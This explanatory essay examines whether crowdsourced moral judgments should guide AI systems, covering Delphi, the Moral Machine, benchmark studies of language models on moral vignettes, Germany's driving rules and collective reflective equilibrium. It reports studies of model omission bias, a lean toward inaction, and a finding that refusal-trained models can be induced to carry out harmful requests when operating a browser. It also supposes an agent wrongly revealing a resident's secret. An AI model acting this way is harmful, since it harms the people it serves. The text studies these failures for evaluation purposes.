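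They compare Delphi with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. The ox had a weight that anyone could check, but a moral question has no such answer for the average to converge on. They also point out that a model trained on public judgments could inherit prejudices held by majorities, such as the prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe. People change such norms by arguing about them, but nobody can argue with a statistical summary of what crowdworkers once said. The crowdworkers also have no control over the model's new verdicts, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for those verdicts.

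Talat and colleagues also question whether the data are about morality. Delphi classified drinking soy milk when allergic to soy as bad, which is health advice. When a model puts medical, religious and political judgments under one label, a user can't tell which kind of mistake she would be making.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) say they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments, and that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on daily life. They defend learning from examples because fixed principles often conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings, and because researchers who choose the principles bring in more of their own values. But they accept that a model trained only on popular judgments will pick up popular prejudices.

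A system could partly address the objection about prescriptive wording by reporting, for example, that 70 percent of a named group of respondents called an act wrong, which describes their views without adopting them. This would not help when the verdicts control something. Researchers have used Delphi to steer characters in text games away from harmful actions and to select sentences for stories. In such uses its verdicts function as rules, and someone has to justify using a particular group's judgments as rules.

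### How the survey's distortions reach the system

Reducing the answers for each case to a single label erases disagreement. Suppose 99 percent of respondents accept the system telling the nurse when Mrs. Novak is in immediate danger, and 52 percent accept it when she faces only discomfort. If the engineers label both cases "acceptable", the model cannot learn that respondents were split on the second. Training on every separate answer preserves this information, but users won't see it if the system displays only the most likely verdict.

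When only a few raters choose a label by majority vote, the label can hide public disagreement and also reflect the minority view. If the public is split 60 to 40, a majority of three randomly chosen people will take the minority's side about 35 percent of the time.

A model can learn to respond to a vignette's wording instead of its facts. If all the vignettes about the nurse mention the residents who will avoid the hospital, while those about the daughter mention the residents who will need it, the system may favor telling the nurse because of the wording. Assigning wordings at random, as in the care-home survey, prevents this, and engineers can test the finished system by giving it the same case in both wordings.

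Two answers that seem inconsistent are only a reason to investigate. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi called becoming a robot bad and becoming a cyborg acceptable. Delphi's answers may reflect different associations with the two words, or a real difference between the two changes, since a cyborg is still partly human. To find out which, a researcher would have to describe both changes in the same detail without using either word.

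Every trained system also has to extrapolate to cases that few or no respondents judged. In the Moral Machine, each group had at most five characters. Noothigattu and colleagues' model multiplies a weight by the number of victims of each type, so it treats 50 victims of one type as ten times as important as five. Respondents never endorsed that, and some might have said that rules about swerving or passengers should matter as much in large accidents as in small ones. Delphi's verdicts on Christmas presents show a similar problem in a language model, and it's even harder to predict which unusual cases a language model will get wrong.

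The care-home engineers can reduce these problems by storing, for each case, the number of people who gave each rating, the exact wording, the cases shown before it and the answer options. They should also record the range of cases the survey covered. If a resident's situation falls outside that range or respondents were nearly evenly split, the system can then refer the decision to a person instead of producing a verdict that looks as well supported as any other.

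### Written principles in current models

Delphi learned mostly from verdicts on cases, whereas the leading developers now give written principles a much larger role. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents a document that Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

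OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to assess model answers to contested questions, then compared their preferences with the Model Spec. The preferences broadly agreed with the document. OpenAI reworded some principles in response to the disagreements, but the company chose which changes to make.

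This resembles a method that Jiang and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that ethics has to both correct principles that clash with firm judgments and reject popular judgments that conflict with justice.

Even with written principles, engineers still need judgments about specific cases. "Respect residents' privacy" and "protect residents from serious harm" both sound right, but together they don't determine whether the system should tell the nurse about Mrs. Novak. Vignettes can show where such principles conflict and which exceptions people would accept. The engineers could then write an exception with its reason, such as "tell the nurse if the resident is likely to die, because there may be no later chance to help", and test it on new cases. A resident or her daughter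 can read and challenge that sentence, unlike a weight inside a model.

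## Testing language models with moral vignettes

Once the care-home engineers have a language model that judges cases, they can give it the vignettes that people rated and compare its answers with theirs. Researchers have tested dozens of models this way, but mostly versions from 2023 to early 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Those scores are a poor guide to current models, but the measurement problems in those studies can affect a test of any model.

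### A procedure for the care home

The engineers first choose a human benchmark, the group whose answers they will compare with the model's. This could be all 300 survey respondents, only the nurses, or only the residents' families, and the model may match one group better than another. The engineers then give the model all 48 vignettes, with the same wording and response scale that people saw. They start a new conversation for each vignette so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. For the closest comparison, they would use only the first rating each person gave.

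Models usually generate answers partly at random, so the engineers ask each question ten times. The ten answers show only how much one model varies when the prompt (the text it receives) stays the same, so they are not equivalent to answers from ten people. The engineers also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options and whether their labels are numbers or letters. With two orders and two sets of labels, the test requires 48 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 1,920 answers.

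Models will sometimes refuse to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a January 2026 study of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, the models occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard message asking the model to choose an option. This turns a refusal into a forced choice, so the engineers should record how often they send such a message and report the resulting answers separately.

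Finally, the engineers compare both overall agreement and the effect of each factor. Suppose most people accept the system telling someone in 36 of the 48 vignettes, and a request for secrecy lowers their acceptance by 20 points. A model that calls every case acceptable will agree with the majority 75 percent of the time, even though a request for secrecy has no effect on its answers. Another model might be stricter than people overall and agree with them less often, yet show the same 20-point drop when secrecy is requested. Recalibrating the second model would be much easier than training the first to take secrecy into account.

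### The Moral Machine on 52 models

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave written versions of the Moral Machine's accidents to four models. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models from 2023 and 2024. Each model judged between 5,000 and 50,000 accidents and had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". From these choices, they calculated the same nine average effects (AMCEs) that Awad and colleagues had calculated for the website's users, then combined the differences into one number:

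distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. A distance of 0 means that each of the model's effects equals the corresponding human effect.

| Models | Distance from human users |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, five versions | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, with 70 billion parameters | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9 to 1.0 |
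| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, with 2 or 9 billion parameters | About 2.0 |

The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Newer versions were not reliably closer. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 in version 3 to 0.9 in version 3.5, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

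These distances are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that answered at random would have nine effects of zero, and its distance would be about 1.1, by a rough calculation from the human effects in the paper. That is slightly better than Claude 3 Opus and not much worse than the typical proprietary model.

A person with firm principles would not do much better. Someone who always saved humans over pets and the larger group over the smaller, and otherwise chose at random, would be at a distance of about 0.9 from the average user. The average combines the choices of millions of people, so it shows moderate effects that few individuals would. GPT-4's effects for species and number were above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. Ahmad and Takemoto treat such results as excessive emphasis on one principle, but anyone who follows a rule consistently will produce effects near 1. To find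 out whether GPT-4 was more uncompromising than people, researchers would have to compare it with individual users.

The formula also penalizes every departure from the human average. GPT-4o favored the young by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people, which increased its distance from that average. But the human figure comes from a forced choice, and many people choose to treat young and old equally when given that option. Training a model to ignore gender and social status would likewise increase its distance.

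### Labels, positions and unbalanced cases

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran Takemoto's test on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

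If the cases are balanced, a model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's cases were not balanced. In 6,385 of the 8,456 accidents about age, choosing Case 1 spared the older group. By these counts, a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor the old by 0.51, and one that always answered "Case 2" would seem to favor the young by the same amount, which is very close to the human figure of 0.49.

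Ahmad and Takemoto used the earlier method to generate their accidents, so this imbalance probably affects the 52 distances too. It may also partly explain why larger models tend to look more human. In Oh and Demberg's tests, the smallest model sometimes followed the labels even when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, so larger models may just be better at reading the options.

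Oh and Demberg then balanced the accidents and gave four open models 16 versions of each prompt, with changes such as different punctuation or a reversed order. The best of the four, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of accidents. It could follow the task, since it spared people 99 percent of the time when nobody else had to die and the options had the usual labels. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models cannot reason about moral dilemmas.

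Their results for separate features allow a more favorable interpretation. For each of six features, they selected about 1,000 accidents in which the two groups differed only in that feature. They counted an answer as flipped unless the model made the same choice under all three prompts, so random guessing would produce flips 75 percent of the time.

| Difference between the groups | Flipped answers, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) |
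|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer lives | 22% |
| High or low social status | 45% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Fit or unfit | 59% |
| Women or men | 70% |

The model answered fairly consistently where nearly everyone agrees, but its choices between saving a man and saving a woman were close to random. A model with no preference between men and women would show the same pattern if forced to choose, because its answer would depend only on the question's format. Researchers can distinguish indifference from confusion by letting models choose to treat both equally, as Bigman and Gray did with people.

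Takemoto's method also discards refusals, which made up about a fifth of Llama 2's answers in the rerun. A larger version of Llama 2 was the only model that refused systematically, and Oh and Demberg had to exclude it for that reason, even though they consider refusing a good response to these dilemmas.

### A driving study with one fixed order

A study needs to vary the order of the options as well as balance their features. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, used a full factorial design for a self-driving car whose brakes fail. For passengers and pedestrians separately, they varied group size, the share of young people, the share of women and the risk of death, each at three levels. The pedestrians crossed either legally or illegally. Five models from 2023 and 2024 judged all 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios.

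GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large chose to save the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always did. Xu and colleagues infer that these models prioritize pedestrians. But saving the pedestrians was always "Case 1" and always meant swerving, so a bias toward swerving or toward the first option would have produced the same answers. The researchers had also revised the prompt over several rounds until the answers were stable, so the consistency may partly reflect the choice of prompt.

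Only the original GPT-4's answers varied enough to estimate the effect of each feature. Its odds of saving the passengers were about nine times as high when all of them were young as when none were. But the chance was tiny to begin with, and the published estimates put it below 2 percent even when all the passengers are young, in a scenario with four people on each side and middling values for everything else. According to the paper's description of its coding, GPT-4 was also more likely to choose hitting pedestrians who were crossing legally, so either its choices followed a very odd pattern or the coding is reversed.

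### Models that lean toward "no"

The form of the question can also bias a model's advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In those that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing.

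In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. Most models leaned toward "no" in both versions, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The participants did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases strongly in these cases, while the participants did not. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases to that training.

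The care-home engineers can measure the two biases by asking each question both ways:

| Question | Model answers "yes" | Model favors telling the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| "Should the system tell the nurse?" | 20% | 20% |
| "Should the system keep quiet?" | 40% | 60% |

In this invented example, the model's answers favor telling the nurse 40 percent of the time on average, a mild preference for inaction. The 40-point difference between the two wordings is a much bigger problem. Engineers would conclude that the model firmly opposes telling the nurse if they asked only the first question, but that it leans toward telling her if they asked only the second.

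Asking whom to harm instead of whom to save can also change the result. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas about people with protected characteristics, such as those that discrimination law covers. All nine models were biased, but the groups they favored depended on the model and on whether the dilemma was about protecting or harming someone.

### Ratings of everyday wrongs

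In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested 21 models, the newest from early 2025, on 116 short vignettes describing bad behavior. Clifford and colleagues wrote the vignettes in 2015 and had a nationally representative sample of Americans rate them. The vignettes are based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis averaged ten answers per vignette for most models.

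The models ranked the six kinds of wrong roughly as people did. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the human average, especially those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger models' judgments were closer to people's. The two results are compatible if very small models' judgments are far from people's because those models can't handle the task, while differences among capable models depend more on how developers train them. Kirgis suspects that such training explains why models from the same company resemble one another, but the study can't test this. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a more capable model will match the public better.

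Distance from the average is also a poor measure of agreement when people are divided. If half the public rates the disloyal joke 1 and half rates it 3, a model that rates it 2 matches the average but agrees with no one, while a model that rates it 1 is one point from the average but agrees with half the public. Researchers can also report how far individual respondents are from the average, so that readers can see whether the model is unusual or on one side of a disagreement.

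### Memorized cases

A language model's training text may include the vignettes used to test it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder et al., 2025) discusses a well-known result by Dillion and colleagues, who found that ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. But all the scenarios came from earlier psychological studies, so the model may have learned from papers that described the scenarios and how people judged them. A high correlation is also easy to get when scenarios range from kindness to murder, because a model can get most of it by distinguishing these extremes.

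A better test changes a familiar case so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the footbridge case, for example, researchers could replace the heavy man with a dummy. A model that still objects to the push is probably matching the story to a known example. Researchers can also write new cases and keep them unpublished until after the test.

### Vignettes that bury the relevant facts

Even a new vignette can make the task too easy, because its author has already picked out the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can pick out these facts themselves in *Discerning What Matters*. In their first experiment, six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of ordinary people answered 12 vignettes from published collections. For each one, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and named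 any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of these answers and said which was better at each step.

For the second experiment, the researchers started from an unpublished collection of stories, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time 586 people judged the answers. Kilov and colleagues analyzed the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, and its estimates convert into the chance that a judge prefers a model's list of relevant features to an ordinary person's:

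| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four of the six models beat people on the published vignettes, but none did on the new ones, and three did significantly worse than people. At later steps, such as giving reasons and drawing conclusions, no model differed significantly from people on the new vignettes.

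Kilov and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the usual tests overestimate models' moral skill, but the second experiment changed several things at once. Its vignettes were new as well as cluttered, so the models may have done worse because they could not rely on memorized cases or because the relevant facts were no longer highlighted. GPT-4o had also rewritten the stories, which may have helped it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need four sets of vignettes, with familiar and new cases each in a clear and a cluttered version.

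The judges are another weakness. They rated the philosophers' answers no higher than those of ordinary people, perhaps because philosophers are no better at this, but perhaps because untrained judges can't recognize a better analysis or prefer a familiar style. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers for each vignette, so a typical person might have done worse against the models.

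*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that critics should test the best models with reasoning enabled. It invites readers to try the models but offers no experiment as evidence. Still, several of the models that did worst in these studies were small or cheap even when they were new, so we can't assume that a current model would fail in the same way.

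### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The distinction matters for predicting behavior because a model that reaches the right answer through a superficial pattern will go wrong when that pattern no longer matches the moral facts.

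The roadmap recommends varying both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of a vignette. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed co-author Joshua May, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict if the lie is for a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday instead of a Tuesday. The roadmap also recommends varying the question format, since in one case models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or let them reply briefly in their own words.

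For the care home, suppose a model correctly objects to telling the nurse after Mrs. Novak asks for secrecy. It may be responding to her wish, or only to the words "has asked the system". The engineers can test this with related versions:

| Change to the vignette | Expected effect on a competent model |
|---|---|
| She has asked the system to play music, instead of asking for secrecy | The objection based on secrecy disappears |
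| She wrote "please keep this between us" in a note to the system | The objection remains |
| It is Tuesday instead of Monday | None |
| She no longer understands the risk | The objection weakens |

The last row assumes that the engineers accept most respondents' view of mental capacity. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, because moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so no single answer key will suit a model that people use worldwide. They suggest that developing separate tests for different cultures may take a global effort. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

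### From verdicts to actions

All these tests show only how a model answers questions. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at a 2026 conference, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts. Only two placed models in interactive scenarios where one choice affects the next, and only one required them to extract the moral facts from raw information.

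Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality far better than they act on it, and that their understanding does not predict their actions. They cite a 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests are easily induced to carry them out when operating a web browser. This finding concerns deliberate misuse by people, so it doesn't show how often a model will act against its own moral judgment in ordinary work. The 2026 study of relational dilemmas found that models' decisions matched what they called right, but both the decisions and the judgments were written answers to vignettes.

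There are good reasons to expect a model's verdicts on vignettes to differ from its behavior as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software). A vignette makes the moral question obvious, while an agent has to notice it in the middle of other work. The agent's instructions may also conflict with its verdict. Finally, an agent acts repeatedly, and a score of 98 percent on separate vignettes would look excellent but would not show how the risk of error accumulates. If an agent has a 2 percent chance each day of wrongly revealing Mrs. Novak's secret, and the days are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent.

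The care-home engineers can measure the gap by running the agent in a simulated home, where it can read medicine records and messages from staff and residents, and can send messages. Its task is to write the evening report for the nurses. The records show that Mrs. Novak's tablets are untouched, and in a message last week she asked the system not to tell anyone. In separate conversations, the engineers give the same model these facts as a vignette and ask what the system should do.

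Suppose the model answers that the system should keep the secret in 90 percent of the vignettes, but the agent reveals it in 40 percent of the simulated evenings. The engineers should read the logs of those evenings before retraining anything. If the agent never opened the old message, it needs a way to find residents' requests. If it read the message but the report form had a required field for missed doses, its instructions conflicted, and the engineers have to decide which takes priority. If it considered her request and decided that the danger outweighed it, the vignette may have left out something the agent found in the records.

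## When public judgments should decide what an AI system does

Suppose the care-home survey avoids every fault described so far, and 70 percent of a representative sample want the system to tell the nurse that Mrs. Novak has stopped taking her tablets. That result alone wouldn't show that the system should do so. The argument also needs a premise connecting what respondents want to what the system ought to do. A larger majority couldn't supply that premise, because even a unanimous public could be wrong.

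The philosopher John Harris thinks the Moral Machine's data have no moral value. As Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) report in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, he compared the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. But unlike the shape of the earth, a policy's legitimacy and people's willingness to go along with it can depend on public opinion. Harris's comparison therefore leaves open several ways that public judgments could bear on what an AI system should do.

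### Premises that could fill the gap

One possible reason to let public judgments decide is democratic legitimacy. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that a law can be legitimate without majority support if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. They count a match with public preferences as a reason for a policy, but one that other reasons can outweigh. A survey is a poor substitute for the democratic process. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not have known that researchers would later build a voting system from their answers. They heard no opposing arguments, and no later election can remove the result. Legitimacy is a reason to show legislators the survey, but not to program the majority's answers into software.

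Another premise is that a system only does good if people accept it. *The Moral Psychology of AI* argues that ethicists' agreement on the best principles would be useless if many laypeople strongly disagreed. Buyers might refuse a car that could sacrifice them, and so lose its safety benefits. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and one crash rule would save 10 more lives a year than another. If the better rule were less popular and kept 5 percent of people from using the cars, it would save 10 lives but lead to about 50 additional deaths.

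This argument depends on how many people would really refuse, which their survey answers may not predict. The premise also gives the most weight to people who can refuse, such as buyers who can keep their old cars, and less to pedestrians, who can't choose whether they encounter the new ones. If buyers wanted cars that protected passengers at any cost to pedestrians, the need for public acceptance would favor those cars too. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that governments could instead use incentives or even coercion to get people to buy more ethical cars.

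Many people's judgments might also be evidence of what is right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than the individuals in it. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, and surveying more people would lower that figure further.

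Savulescu and colleagues accept this kind of evidence with conditions. They think a moral intuition gains support when people in different cultures share it, but loses that support if it comes from prejudice or bias. By this test, the preference of Moral Machine participants for sparing the young has some support, though it was much weaker in the Eastern countries than elsewhere. Ignoring the public would not remove the risk of bias, they add, because ethical theories also rely on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers with unusual backgrounds.

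The remaining premise is respect for the people a decision affects. They have a claim to a say in it that survey respondents in general do not. In the care home, these are mainly the residents and, to a lesser degree, their families and nurses. But even people with a say may not outvote someone on everything. The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) briefly considered robots that lay out patients' medicine. It objected to robots that would force patients to take it, because people must keep the right to decide that for themselves. Telling a nurse doesn't force anyone, so this principle doesn't settle Mrs. Novak's case, but it does mean that no majority of strangers could authorize the system to make her swallow the tablets.

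### What the Moral Machine's authors claim

The Moral Machine team defend using public judgments mostly on grounds of acceptance. In 2018 they proposed the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young as "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", but added that policymakers might not endorse them in the end. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports that the public, experts and citizens of different countries disagree, so the data could not simply dictate a policy. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team's article in Behavioral Scientist, denies that "what is popular is always right" and calls the role of such data "modest yet valuable". According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, team member Jean-François Bonnefon has explained that they included social status to show the limits of using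 such experiments to inform policy.

Furey and Hill (2020) reply in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that members of the same team also built a voting algorithm from the data and wrote that it could arguably make "credible decisions on ethical dilemmas". They are right that this goes further than starting a conversation. Having an algorithm act on the majority's preference requires a justification, and the team's modest claims don't provide one.

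Furey and Hill's other criticisms are less convincing. They argue that the project showed people only cases in which saving the most lives seems right, and so created a false conflict between moral cars and cars people would buy. In one of the cases they offer instead, most people would let a trolley kill five strangers rather than divert it onto their own four children. In the other, it seems wrong for a car to swerve into a passenger who is wearing a seatbelt to spare one who isn't. But permission to protect your own children doesn't show that a manufacturer may program every car to favor its owner's family, and the Moral Machine varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, which raises much the same issue as the seatbelt. Furey and Hill also say that the project did not control for order, but it did check for order effects. They warn that the project will lead to deaths by making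 people wary of self-driving cars, which is possible, but they don't measure the effect.

### The German rules

Germany, by contrast, wrote its rules without polling the public. A former constitutional judge chaired the 14-member Ethics Commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that in August 2017 the federal government adopted a plan to implement the Commission's rules. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the Road Traffic Act as amended, now requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid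 endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal features.

This conflicts with Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing the young. The Commission's reasoning starts from a 2006 judgment on shooting down hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. After the Moral Machine results appeared, a Commission member told Science Media Center, in *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, that German lawmakers would have to apply that judgment to crashes too, and that the constitution rules out discriminatory laws.

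The Commission was more willing to consider the number of victims. It said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if this lowers every road user's risk equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose five pedestrians will be on one side of the road and one on the other, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one alone. Each has a 1 in 6 chance of dying if the car always hits the lone pedestrian and a 5 in 6 chance if it always hits the five, so all six have reason to prefer the first rule. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

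A rule that spares the young fails this test because it raises an 80-year-old's risk from the day it takes effect. Its defenders could reply that everyone is young first, so over a whole life the rule might lower each person's risk of dying early. That argument can't defend a rule based on gender. It also fails for people who are already old when the rule begins, since they would face the higher risk without having been protected by the rule when they were young.

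The Commission did not fully settle even how the number of lives should count. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it thought it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people when several are already in imminent danger. Its members could not agree on such cases and called for more research. Bonnefon complains, in a passage quoted by Paulo and colleagues, that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed". This is a fair criticism of how the Commission handled numbers, but a weaker one of its ban on using personal features, because that ban is based on a right.

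But a legal ban doesn't settle the moral question. Harris faults the Moral Machine for ignoring the law, citing the English case in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy and the court rejected necessity as a defense. Paulo and colleagues answer that laws can be immoral and that democracies change them, sometimes because the public wants something different. They add that sailors act in an emergency, while a legislature regulates crashes it knows will happen. In a constitutional democracy, fundamental rights limit what the majority can enact, but someone must still argue that a given right should apply to a particular case.

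Ignoring age does not guarantee equal protection either. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller. A car could follow the German law exactly and still hit more children than adults. Hölzer also writes that current systems cannot reliably recognize a person's age, gender or social status, so a car often could not follow a rule to spare the young.

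### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues try to take public preferences into account without simply following them. Their method adapts John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and deliberators compare them with several ethical theories. The deliberators may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and ordinary citizens. They aim for a policy that people with different theories could accept, so they don't try to decide which theory is true.

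Deliberators begin by screening the data, a step Savulescu and colleagues call laundering. The answers should not depend on wording, order or a passing mood. Respondents should understand the question, have time to reflect, and represent the whole population. Where possible, citizens' juries then discuss the issue, which can clarify what people meant. Finally, the deliberators check whether plausible moral reasons support the remaining preferences. A preference has a stronger claim to shape policy when more moral theories support it.

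Savulescu and colleagues apply this to cars using three theories. On the strict Kantian view they describe, human dignity requires equal treatment whatever the consequences. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they did not know who they would be in an accident.

| Feature of the victims | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
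| Number | Ignore it and toss a coin, on a strict reading | Save more lives | Save more lives |
| Sex | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Age | Ignore it | Favor the young | Favor the young, perhaps only when the gap is large |
| Disability | Ignore it | Depends on how it affects well-being | Perhaps count only very severe disability |

No theory in the table supports favoring women, so the deliberators should reject that preference however popular it is. Two of the theories support saving more lives, and so does nearly everyone. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 2 of 109 participants chose to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five. Whether to consider age and disability remains open. Participants in that study also favored infants who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu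 and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

The method is better than copying a majority, but their own example shows how much depends on the people applying it. They judge the Moral Machine's data fairly robust because the sample was huge, demographic differences were small, and pictures and text gave similar results. But the survey didn't offer the option of treating people equally, and the absence of that option changed the majority view on gender and social status, so the survey should not have passed the screening for those two features.

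The result of counting theories also depends on which theories are included and how much they overlap. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people who did not know who they would be often made much the same choices as utilitarians. If so, counting the utilitarian and contractualist columns separately partly counts the same argument twice. Adding another egalitarian theory to the table could reverse the result on age. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, which is where developers most need help.

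In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose that human rights should decide when theories and public preferences give no clear answer. They find both the theories and the public divided on whether age should count, so the right to equality favors ignoring it. Hölzer welcomes the proposal but doubts that it adds an independent reason, since the Kantian view already forbids such distinctions. A right can also rule out some policies without determining which of the others to choose. For that choice, Hölzer suggests that cars should brake by default rather than swerve, because swerving creates risks that the car can't reliably predict.

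Interest in the method now extends beyond cars. A national research program in Singapore, led by Savulescu and Sumytra Menon, is named after collective reflective equilibrium and includes AI among its subjects, according to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted.

### Prejudice, ignorance, minorities and lasting disagreement

A prejudice can be stable, sincere and easy to replicate, so screening out answers that come from bad wording may not remove it. Researchers can look for prejudice by checking whether a preference depends on a false belief. In the study with the infants, participants always favored the child without a disability, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues cite psychological research showing that most people, including doctors, misjudge how a disability would affect their own happiness, and surveys in which disabled people often report high satisfaction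 with their lives. Researchers could show this evidence to a random half of respondents. If the preference is weaker in that half, it rested partly on a mistake, and the informed answers are the better guide.

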